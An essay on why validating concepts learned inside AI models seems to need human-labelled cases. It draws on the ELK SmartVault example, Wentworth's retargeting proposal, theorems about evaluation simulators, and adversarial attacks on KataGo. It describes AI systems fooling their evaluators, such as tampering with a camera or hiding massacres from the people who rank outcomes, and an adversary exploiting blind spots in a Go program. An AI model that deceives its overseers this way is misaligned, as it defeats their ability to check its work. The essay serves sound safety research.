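# Why validating a learned concept seems to require cases humans can already label

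## Concepts inside a model and what it means to check one

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained AI systems. Most of these are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Researchers call the numbers passed between layers activations, and try to match patterns in them with things people already have words for, such as a face, a diamond or a healthy patient.

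A match between a pattern in a model's activations and a concept is a hypothesis that needs checking. People usually check it by gathering cases whose answers they know and seeing whether the pattern tracks those answers. This is enough for many purposes. It is less clear how much the check shows about cases people cannot judge for themselves, where reading the model's internal state would help them most.

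### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, centres its discussion of this problem on the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It has a camera pointed at the room and many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. Operating the actuators well is too complicated for a person, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video scores well.

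A video can look good while the room is in a bad state. One action sequence might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and another might put a false picture in front of the camera. In both cases the predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal and gets a high score. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may get around any set of sensors. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more equipment to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

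But to forecast the video well, the predictor has to track more than the video. If the camera will show a diamond because a robber is about to put up a fake screen, the predictor must somehow represent the robber and the screen, or its forecast would be right only by luck. An AI system's world model is the part that represents how its environment works and that the system uses to predict what will happen. Much of a world model consists of latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe. For example, the predictor observes the brightness of each pixel but not whether the diamond is in the room, so the diamond's presence is a latent variable.

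Christiano and colleagues make this concrete by supposing the predictor is a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The predictor fixes the variables it is given (the first part of the video and the actions), computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, and uses that distribution to predict the rest of the video. They expect real networks to be much messier, but they use the Bayes net because a good method should work there too, and because it is easier to see how a method fails when every part of the system has a name.

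People also have world models, and most of what they care about is among the latent variables. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts from this observation, noting that people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. A concept's referent is the thing or property in the world that the concept is about. "Tree" has many referents, and even an observer with a very different mind could notice the pattern and find it useful, since the observer can learn about other trees by examining one. "Ghost" presumably has none, so an assistant who wants to make somebody's ghosts happy has nothing to act on. Wentworth's problem is to identify which things in the world (or which variables in another model), if any, correspond to a latent variable in one model.

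He also describes what can happen when nobody has solved the problem. An AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds and learns from their rankings. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but give it an ordinary rank if the killing was not photographed. The system learns that massacres should be kept out of the news.

For the SmartVault, the referent is easy to name. It is a particular stone, which is normally either in the room or somewhere else. The hard part is connecting the stone's location to something in the predictor's activations.

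### Two ways to get every label right

Christiano and colleagues propose attaching a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A very simple reporter that answers one fixed question is what interpretability researchers call a probe, a simple function, often linear, that reads a property off a model's activations. A linear probe for the diamond would multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and answer "yes" if the total passed a threshold.

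Determining the weights requires labels. A label is an answer for a particular case that people treat as correct when they fit or test a concept. Here a label would be "present" or "gone", attached to one video and its accompanying actions. People fit the concept by adjusting the weights until its answers agree with the labels, and test it by comparing its answers with labels on cases not used for fitting.

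Since the labels come from people, Christiano and colleagues start with situations that people can follow. A weak AI operates the vault, and its plans are simple enough for people to understand from the video and the list of actions. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but too clumsily to fool anyone. The easy set consists of the cases that humans can answer reliably and can recognise as such. The tested range is the kinds of case that the test cases are drawn from, and cases from a different range or mix are off-distribution. Christiano and colleagues hope that a reporter fitted on the easy set will still give true answers off-distribution, when a much stronger AI runs the vault. They find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to represent what is going on, and translating that representation into human terms may be the most natural way to answer questions.

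There is another way to match the labels, and a little notation makes it easier to see. Let *s* be the predictor's internal state, *v* the video (including the forecast part) and *a* the actions. A person who wants to answer a question *q* first forms a picture of the situation, covering such matters as where the diamond is and whether there is a robber, and then takes the answer from that picture. Write this last step as *g*(*q*, picture). Two reporters can share the same *g* and differ in where the picture comes from:

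- Direct translator: *g*(*q*, *T*(*s*))
- Human simulator: *g*(*q*, *H*(*v*, *a*))

*T* is a translation from the predictor's variables into human ones. Suppose the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". *T* then finds the diamond among the points and checks which human description fits its position. *H* is the inference a person would draw from watching the video and reading the list of actions. So the direct translator answers from the predictor's internal representation of the world, and the human simulator answers as a human evaluator would, including the evaluator's mistakes.

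On an ordinary night, nobody could tell the direct translator from the human simulator because both give the same answers. If a robber breaks in but the vault stops him, the diamond stays on its pedestal in full view. The direct translator answers "yes" because the predictor's state represents the diamond as being in the room. The human simulator also answers "yes", since a person watching would conclude that it is there. If the robber walked out with the diamond in front of a working camera, both would answer "no".

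Suppose the stronger AI finds a plan that corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The camera keeps showing a diamond while the robber carries the real one away. The predictor's state includes both the corruption and the theft, because it needs them to forecast the video, so the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there. A person would see a diamond and a list of harmless-looking actions, so the human simulator answers "yes".

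The intended concept is the one people mean to pick out, in this case "the diamond is in the vault", and it gives the correct answer in every case that has one. "A person would believe that the diamond is in the vault" is a rival concept, meaning that it agrees with the intended concept on every tested case but differs on at least one untested case.

If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters score equally well on them. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason to expect gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, to produce the direct translator in that case. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case, so they keep revising a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail. They are not predicting that training will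 produce a human simulator, and a reader who only wants to know what usually happens could reasonably ask for experiments.

### Why anyone wants to point at a concept

A trustworthy answer about the diamond would be useful as an alarm. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed going further by taking a concept from inside an AI system and making it the system's goal. He assumes that the system has an internal concept for something people would be content to have it pursue, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can take in a goal and look for ways to reach it. Researchers would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. The SmartVault's planner would then look for plans that keep the diamond in the room, as the predictor represents it, rather than for videos that people like.

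Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that the search would be so easy to redirect. One pointed out that a chess engine gets much of its strength from heuristics for winning, which would be useless to an engine trying to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answered that people take on arbitrary new jobs all the time, so human brains at least seem to contain a search process that accepts new goals. He was more worried about the target, and wrote that a target that is not quite right means "game over" with a superintelligent system.

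Because of that worry, much depends on the check. When a concept serves as a target, a search process looks for situations where the concept scores high, and it may well find ones that no tester thought of. If the concept turned out to be the human simulator's version of "the diamond is in the vault", the search would again favour plans that fool the camera. John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research strategy, still includes the proposal to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then retarget the search, though he describes the question of how networks come to represent the structure of their environment as wide open.

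The proposal draws on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth set out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He uses "abstraction" to mean a short summary of a system that keeps whatever matters for predicting things far away from it. For a gas in a sealed box, the summary is the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Collisions scramble everything else so quickly that no observer, however intelligent, could use it to predict the gas a little later. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have such summaries, that these are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. If so, a good predictor would very likely contain something close to the human concept of a diamond. Wentworth's later work on natural latents gives precise conditions for a latent variable to count as such a summary.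 In the discussion below the essay, he added that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. As support, he pointed out that people learn what others mean by a word from a modest number of examples. If he is right, few close alternatives remain once a concept matches a modest number of labels.

Wentworth called the hypothesis an empirical claim and said in 2021 that the tools for testing it did not yet exist. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an overview of the evidence, follows John Maxwell in distinguishing a stronger "unique" version from a weaker "useful" one. In the unique version, humans and AI systems converge on one set of abstractions. In the useful version, there are many workable abstractions, but few enough that a capable system will probably have the human ones among its own. Someone would still have to find out which of the system's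 concepts is the human one, and the natural way is to test candidates on labelled cases.

### Known, hidden and unsettled answers

Suppose researchers have a candidate for a model's internal concept of "the diamond is in the vault". They might consult it in situations that differ in how much people could say about whether the diamond is there.

The labels come from known-answer cases, in which people can tell whether the diamond is there. For example, the diamond may sit in plain view, a thief may carry it out past a working camera, or a fake screen may rip and reveal the trick.

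In a hidden-answer case, a correct answer exists but people cannot tell what it is. Such cases can look easy. In the transistor attack, for example, someone who watched the doctored video would answer "yes" without hesitation and be wrong. This is why the definition of the easy set requires people to recognise which of their answers are reliable. If confidence were enough, the set would include the transistor attack with a false label.

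In an unsettled case, the concept does not determine an answer. Imagine that a laser splits the diamond and the robber leaves with half of it. Someone who knew everything about every atom in the building could still be unsure whether "the diamond" is in the vault, because nobody has decided what the phrase means in that case. Christiano and colleagues set border cases aside. They count a reporter as failing only when its answer is unambiguously wrong about something concrete and the predictor's internal state contains the information needed to answer correctly.

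Diamonds are an easy example because unsettled cases hardly ever come up. "Healthy" is harder. A doctor can label a patient with pneumonia. A patient whose aggressive tumour is too small for any scan to detect is a hidden-answer case. A person with well-controlled diabetes is an unsettled case, because whether they count as healthy depends on who is asking and why. One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* expected the same difference between "tree", which depends mostly on trees, and "justice", which also depends on human instincts and their evolutionary history. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that an AI system's network may well contain concepts for the things people care about, and that those concepts may be very fuzzy.

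Anyone who wants to rely on a concept from inside a model faces two questions. The first is whether success on cases with known answers can justify trusting the concept on cases whose answers exist but are hidden from us. The second is what should happen when the system encounters an unsettled case, where neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct.

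## The argument that every test relies on cases with known answers

A pessimistic answer to the first question goes like this:

1. A test compares a concept's verdict on a case with the correct answer for that case.
2. Testers have correct answers only for cases that people can settle.
3. At least one rival concept agrees with the intended concept on every case that people can settle.
4. Therefore no test separates the intended concept from that rival.

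In the SmartVault example, the human simulator's concept is a rival that agrees with the intended concept on every case humans can label correctly. Testers could add ten thousand nights on which a thief walks out past a working camera, and the two concepts would still give the same answers.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premises do not imply the stronger claim that passing tests gives no reason to trust the concept on hidden-answer cases. A doctor who cannot rule out a rare disease may still have good reason to think the patient does not have it, and a tester may be in the same position with a rival concept.

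More ingenious labelling widens the set of cases that people can settle, but it does not defeat premise 3, because a new rival agrees with the intended concept on the wider set. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer checks for three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, and the operator's label exposes the error. A better-informed rival gets it right by drawing the best conclusion from the video that human knowledge allows, which amounts to checking for all hundred weaknesses. It still misses the transistor attack, which relies on physics no human knows.

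### Which premise each proposal denies

Most of the responses researchers have proposed deny one of the argument's premises. Another approach accepts the conclusion and has the model refuse to answer outside the tested range.

| Proposal | Where it departs from the argument |
|---|---|
| Take labels from later outcomes, instruments or proofs | Denies premise 2: testers can obtain a correct answer to a case that nobody could have judged directly |
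| Examine how the model computes its verdict | Denies premise 1: a test can look at something other than the verdict |
| Show that the concept meets strict statistical conditions | Denies premise 3: the conditions leave no room for a rival that differs much |
| Check whether the answers fit together | Denies premise 1: a test can compare answers with each other |
| Extend the easy set step by step | Denies premise 2 as a fixed limit: concepts that pass on easy cases help people settle harder ones |
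| Refuse to answer outside the tested range | Denies nothing: nobody relies on the concept where the tests are uninformative |

Premise 1 has drawn the most inventive objections. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which drew 197 proposals. One entrant, Sam Marks, suggested requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that its answers change little when the world changes little. For example, a thief might attempt a series of burglaries, each time putting up a false screen in front of the camera. This takes one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and a human viewer sees nothing. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports nine thefts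 and then answers that the diamond is safe. A tester could notice this jump without knowing the right answer for the tenth attempt.

The Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one sentence barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply too, and the human simulator could easily be the smoother of the two.

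Many other entries had the same problem. An entrant added a requirement beyond matching the labels, and the Alignment Research Center described a bad reporter that met it. Some of these counterexamples rest on what the Center regarded as extra pessimistic assumptions, so they do not prove that every such requirement fails. But they do show that to escape the argument, anyone who proposes a check without labels must also show that bad reporters fail it.

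### How much a clean test record guarantees

Suppose testers draw 1,000 cases at random from some mix of situations, and the concept gets every one right. If its error rate on that mix were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.3%. A higher error rate would make the result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.3%. For *n* cases with no errors, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

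This bound is useful because testers can apply it without understanding the network, and it holds however strange the concept's mistakes are. But they have to draw cases at random, since hand-picked cases do not represent any particular mix, and they have to label them correctly. They also have to choose the concept before they see the results. Interpretability tools can produce a great many candidates, and the more that researchers test, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by chance. If they try 1,000 candidates on the same 1,000 cases and keep one that made no errors, the bound loosens from 0.3% to about 1%.

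The bound also applies only to the mix that the testers drew from. To see what happens under a new mix, let test(*x*) and new(*x*) be the probabilities of a case *x* under the two mixes, and let wrong(*x*) be 1 if the concept gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then:

new error rate = Σ new(*x*) · wrong(*x*) = Σ test(*x*) · [new(*x*) / test(*x*)] · wrong(*x*)

If no case is more than ten times as likely under the new mix as under the old one, the ratio in brackets never exceeds 10, so the new error rate is at most ten times the old one, or about 3%. If the ratio can reach 100, the bound rises to about 30%. Somewhere above 300, the bound passes 100% and becomes useless.

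For example, suppose someone tampers with the camera on one test night in 500, and the concept is wrong on all of those nights and right on the rest. Its error rate is 0.2%, and it has roughly a 13% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a mistake. If tampering becomes ten times as common, the concept will be wrong 2% of the time, which is within the 3% bound. But if a planner uses the concept as its target and tampering scores well, the planner might tamper every night. Tampering would then be 500 times as common as it was in testing, and every answer would be wrong.

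The transistor attack is a worse problem. The weak AI that ran the vault during testing could not have carried it out, so its probability under the test mix was zero. The ratio then has a zero denominator, so there is no number to multiply the old error rate by. A concept could be wrong about every transistor attack and still have an error rate of zero on the test mix. Running a million clean cases instead of a thousand would give testers a far tighter bound for ordinary nights, but still no bound for this attack. Testers may not know whether the denominator is zero, since they would need to know how likely their test mix made cases they never thought of.

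### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Testers often have plenty of unlabelled cases from the new situation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) studies when these can make up for the missing labels. It starts from the generous assumption that the tester knows the old mix of cases perfectly, including the probability of every answer to every case, and knows exactly how often each case comes up in the new mix. The tester lacks only the answers in the new mix.

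Even so, they prove that without further assumptions, the tester can work out a classifier's accuracy on the new mix if and only if the available information determines the probability of each answer to each new case. Grading a classifier on the new mix is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier for it.

A medical example shows how the assumptions matter. Suppose a crude concept of "healthy" counts everyone as healthy unless they cough. At the clinic where researchers test it, 40 of every 100 patients are ill. Half of the ill patients cough and none of the healthy ones do, so the concept mislabels 20 of every 100 patients. At a second clinic, 40 of every 100 patients cough, and nobody has diagnosed them yet.

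The second clinic's unlabelled records fit two explanations that imply different error rates. The clinic may just attract more people with coughs. A patient without a cough is then as likely to be ill as before, which was one time in four, so 15 of the 60 patients without coughs are ill and the error rate has fallen to 15%. Or the illness may be more common in that town, with half of the people who have it coughing, as before. The 40 coughing patients then imply 80 ill ones, of whom 40 have no cough, and the error rate has doubled to 40%.

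Statisticians call the first kind of change covariate shift and the second label shift. The tester can calculate the new error rate by assuming either one, but the results differ. Garg and colleagues use an example like this to show that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method, which uses the classifier's own confidence. If the classifier gets 8% of the labelled cases wrong, the method finds the confidence level that 8% of those cases fall below. If 20% of the unlabelled cases fall below the same level, it predicts a 20% error rate. Across a range of image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. So useful estimates are possible when the shift is of a familiar kind. The method would probably not help with the transistor attack, though, because a reporter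 that imitates a human viewer would be as confident about the doctored video as about an ordinary night. Garg and colleagues accept that their method, like any other, must fail on some shifts.

### A theorem about training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of the argument that applies to training. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with special variables for an agent's decisions and for the score it is trained to maximise. Here the decision is an answer to a question about a variable *Y*. An evaluator makes a best guess about *Y* from what they can observe, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

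The agent can face different distributions, which are different ways the variables in its environment can behave. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it gets the best achievable expected score on each one. It is honest if it always gives the answer most probable according to its own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. Evaluators who know the truth can therefore reward honesty by rewarding true answers. This can fail when the agent meets a distribution that was not part of its training.

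One example is an agent that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training snippets and gets every label right. An agent that predicts whether the code is correct and an agent that predicts what the engineer would answer therefore both get a perfect score during training. They disagree when they later receive snippets with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, because the engineer would label that code correct.

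The general result is their Lemma 1. Training is ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviour is optimal for both on every training distribution. Suppose that on some other distribution, anything optimal for the second objective is very bad for the first. Then a training method that might return any agent that is capable on the training distributions might return one that pursues the second objective. To prove this, take an agent that is optimal for the second objective everywhere. It is also optimal for the first on the training distributions, so the training method might return it, but it does very badly by the first objective on the other distribution.

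Two theorems apply this idea to evaluators. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an "evaluation simulator" if it answers as the evaluator would, whether or not the evaluator is human.

- **Theorem 5.1:** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- **Theorem 5.2:** If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some on another distribution, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

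A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's judgement differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, an engineer who always overlooks one type of bug makes learnable mistakes, but occasionally pressing the wrong key isn't learnable, because the agent still does best by giving the true answer.

The paper's title is broader than its result. Theorem 5.2 rules out certainty, and only for training methods that depend on behaviour alone and are indifferent between capable agents. Much of the conclusion is already contained in the indifference condition, which means that, for all the developers know, training could return either agent. The theorem would not apply to developers who had good reason to think that training favours honest agents, or who could reward an agent for what happens inside it. It shows that perfect feedback does not by itself prevent training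 from producing the evaluation simulator, but it gives no estimate of how often that would happen.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent use the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. In the SmartVault, this would remove the need to translate the predictor's variables into human ones. In one way this makes the result more worrying, because the ambiguity remains even without the translation problem. But the theorems do not cover a model whose variables are very different from the developers', where Friedl and colleagues say it may be hard even to define an honest answer. Theorem 5.1 also requires, among other technical conditions, that the answer affects the score only directly and not through other changes in the environment.

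The paper is about training, but its notion of ambiguity also applies to validation. A behavioural test can be treated as any procedure that takes a concept's verdicts on the tested cases and returns "pass" or "fail". If two concepts give the same verdicts on those cases, the procedure receives the same input from both and must return the same result. This holds whether or not the agent is capable and whatever the training method favours, but it doesn't show which concept training is likely to have produced.

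Theorem 5.1 has a counterpart in validation. If the test labels contain the engineer's systematic mistakes, a tester who insists on a perfect score will reject the intended concept and keep the one that matches the engineer's opinion. So when a promising candidate conflicts with a label, the tester has reason to recheck the label before rejecting the candidate.

### Grue and quus

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman presented a version of this problem that he called the new riddle of induction. An object is "grue" if someone observes it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones people first observe after *t* will be blue rather than green.

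Goodman rejected the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. He argued that whether a definition has to mention a time depends on which words one starts with. He defined "bleen" to apply to blue things observed before *t* and green things not observed before *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention *t* to define "green". Goodman concluded that some predicates support predictions from past cases and others do not, and that the past cases alone do not determine which ones do.

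Saul Kripke, writing about Wittgenstein in 1982, raised a similar puzzle about meaning. In his example, a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. The person works out 68 + 57, answers 125, and says they had always meant "plus". Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes that claim true. All their previous answers fit "quus" just as well, and if they cite a rule they once gave themselves for adding, the sceptic can ask what they meant by the words in the rule.

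Premise 3 is closer to Goodman's riddle than to Kripke's sceptical puzzle. Goodman assumes that emeralds will turn out to have some colour and asks which prediction the evidence supports. Similarly, the diamond is either in the vault or not after a transistor attack, even if people cannot tell. Kripke's sceptic goes further and questions whether people's past use of a word fixes what they mean by it in new cases. If the sceptic is right, it is unclear whether there is an intended concept to validate. The numbered argument does not need this conclusion, and the problem it describes would remain even for people who knew exactly what they meant. David Lewis's reply, that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what a word means, would help with both puzzles.

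### Whether the argument proves too much

Goodman's trick makes premise 3 easy to satisfy, because reversing any concept's answer on one untested case produces a rival concept. This works for "cat" as well as for "the diamond is in the vault". But image classifiers learn to recognise cats in photographs that were not in their training data, and children learn the word from a handful of animals. If the argument showed that testing gives no reason for trust, it would seem that nobody should trust a cat classifier, or even a child who says there is a cat in the garden.

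Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a similar objection in a different dispute. They respond to the claim that training will probably produce AI systems that hide their real goals, because there are more possible goals of that kind that would do well in training. They point out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. In one of their examples, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of ways to assign answers to them while getting all 992 sums right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those assignments do very badly on the remaining sums, but the network still generalised to new ones.

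They also describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who searched for networks that generalise badly. They found networks with near-perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% accuracy on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these were close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on the new data. Ordinary training therefore avoids bad networks even when many are nearby, which is strong evidence against using the number of possible rival concepts to judge how likely training is to produce one. A concept could be right about the diamond on every night except one arbitrary Tuesday, but there is no reason to expect gradient descent to produce it.

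The human simulator follows a single rule with no arbitrary exception. It is the same rule that people used to make the labels, when they watched the video and decided what they believed. The simulator also generalises in the sense that matters in these experiments, because it keeps predicting the labels correctly on new cases from the same source. Evidence that networks learn real patterns instead of memorising their data therefore counts against the arbitrary Tuesday exception but does not favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

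People know that cat classifiers work because they looked at new photographs and could see whether there was a cat in them. Engineers used years of such checks to discard training methods that generalised badly. Word learning has a similar safeguard, because adults can correct a child who calls a fox a cat. The child also has much the same senses and brain as the adults, so its first guess is likely to be close to what they meant. Nobody can correct a model's answers on cases that nobody can judge, and the model may or may not share enough with people for its first guess to be close. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about whether it does.

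The objection therefore refutes the claim that tests provide no evidence, but it does not refute the numbered argument. For example, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 9% chance that a candidate is the intended concept, a 1% chance that it is the human simulator's version, and a 90% chance that it is something confused that would almost certainly fail. The candidate then passes every test. This all but rules out the confused alternatives, so the researcher's confidence that it is the intended concept should rise from 9% to about 90%, with about 10% on the human simulator's version. The tests have provided a great deal of evidence. But the odds between the two remaining possibilities are still nine to one, because both were certain to pass, and more tests of the same kind would not change those odds.

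How much the remaining 10% matters depends on how people use the concept. It might be acceptable in an alarm that supplements the cameras, but much less so in a target for a planner that will search for cases where the two concepts differ. Christiano and colleagues insist on methods that work in the worst case because they fear that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

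The starting odds therefore have to come from outside the tests, such as from knowledge of what training tends to produce. One hope is that training favours simple functions and that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator, because it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this advantage lasts, because the translation may get longer as the predictor grows, while the human simulator stays the same size. For example, a reporter that outputs the number of people in a room can be fairly simple if the predictor represents solid objects, but has to be more complicated if it represents molecules, atoms or fields. At some point the translation could become more complicated than the model of human reasoning, and a preference for simplicity would then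 favour the human simulator. They concede that the example is not very realistic and that physics has a limited number of layers, but they think other mismatches between a predictor's variables and human ones could have the same effect.

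## Getting labels from outcomes, instruments and proofs

According to premise 2, testers have correct answers only for cases that people can settle. If this means cases that people can judge by looking at the evidence and thinking about it, as the viewers of the SmartVault videos do, the premise is false. People also settle cases they could never have judged that way, by waiting to see what happens, building an instrument, or running a procedure that they trust more than their own opinion. The question then becomes which cases these other methods can settle.

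### Waiting and measuring

The simplest way to get labels is to wait for the outcome. A forecaster may be unable to tell on Monday whether it will rain on Thursday, but by Friday the answer is known. If a weather model seems to contain the concept "rain in three days", researchers can test the concept against years of rainfall records without judging any weather maps themselves.

The same method would catch the transistor attack. The doctored video fools anyone who watches it, but in the morning the owner can open the vault and have a jeweller examine what is on the pedestal. The label for that night is then "gone". The human simulator gets it wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so one inspection separates two reporters that ten thousand ordinary nights could not. The owner has to trust the jeweller and trust that nothing relevant changed before the inspection. If a robber took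 the diamond at midnight and returned it at five, the label for midnight would be wrong.

Some questions can't be answered, however long we wait, until someone builds an instrument. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. In Friedl and colleagues' causal diagrams, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's decision, which makes a latent variable observable to him. His observation did not depend on the calculation being right, so it could correct the calculation as well as confirm it.

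Galle's contemporaries could trust a telescope because it agreed with the naked eye on objects visible with either, and because they understood how lenses work. People can trust a thermometer at temperatures nobody could touch for similar reasons. But a trusted instrument can later break. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an AI system answers weather questions from one station's reports, and the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". Anyone who checked the answers against that gauge would mark "no wind" as correct during a gale. Checking them against a second station would expose the mistake, unless its gauge had also jammed.

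Measurement can also show that researchers have misjudged a concept. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes training a small language model to associate an invented word with very short answers. When he and his colleagues asked the model for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack", which they thought was clearly wrong. They then asked for a tiramisu recipe and requested "a lack answer", and the model replied with a few clipped words. Measuring the length of the replies showed that "lack" worked as a synonym for this model, although an English speaker would be unlikely to choose it. The invented word might mean more than "short", though, so a synonym that passed this test could still differ from it in other ways.

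### A game whose rules supply the answers

Games provide unlimited labels. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Even professionals may disagree about who is ahead in the middle of a game, but a beginner can count the score once it is over.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. One output of its network estimates its chance of winning from the current position. It learned to make these estimates by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won each game, so its labels contained no human mistakes. If plentiful, accurate labels were enough to produce the right concept, KataGo should have learned a very good concept of "winning".

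Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started with random weights and trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps before each move, a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo searching ten million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary still loses to human amateurs.

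It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records. He used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving the bot a huge head start of nine stones.

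KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The rules were always enough to label a doomed ring, but such positions were presumably too rare in ordinary play for anyone to notice the error. The adversary then produced them in game after game. A planner causes the same kind of shift when it starts tampering with the camera every night because tampering scores well.

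The experiment also shows that a test becomes much stronger when testers can combine reliable labels with a search for failures. KataGo would have had an excellent record in a random sample of its games. The adversary found the flaw because every game ended in a win or a loss, and the training process used that result to determine which moves to repeat. The adversary could not have learned in this way to fool a reporter about the diamond without a label, after each attempt, for where the diamond really was.

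The failures were hard to repair even after they were found. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring trick was already under way. The original adversary stopped winning and lost all 50 games in one set. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to break later versions and to build better defences:

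- **More training on ring positions:** A new adversary beat the strongest KataGo network of May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence:** The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final network could beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A fresh attacker with less than 5% of its training compute won 81% of games against it at 512 steps per move.
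- **A different type of network:** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. Ring attacks beat this one too.

To a human player, the successful attacks differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs still fail to represent a shape that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples of it. Each batch of labels corrected KataGo's judgement on positions close to those in the batch, but it could still misjudge a slightly different ring. Someone validating a concept therefore has reason not to assume that fixing a discovered error has fixed the concept.

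An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues raises a different problem. It won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that used no search, by tricking it into passing too soon and ending the game. KataGo controlled a large area, but the area did not count under the scoring rules for computer Go because a few stray enemy stones were inside it. Human players normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo did lose under the rules it was set up to use, but those rules would have given the wrong label to a person who wanted to know who was winning as most players understand it.

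### Chess concepts that nobody had

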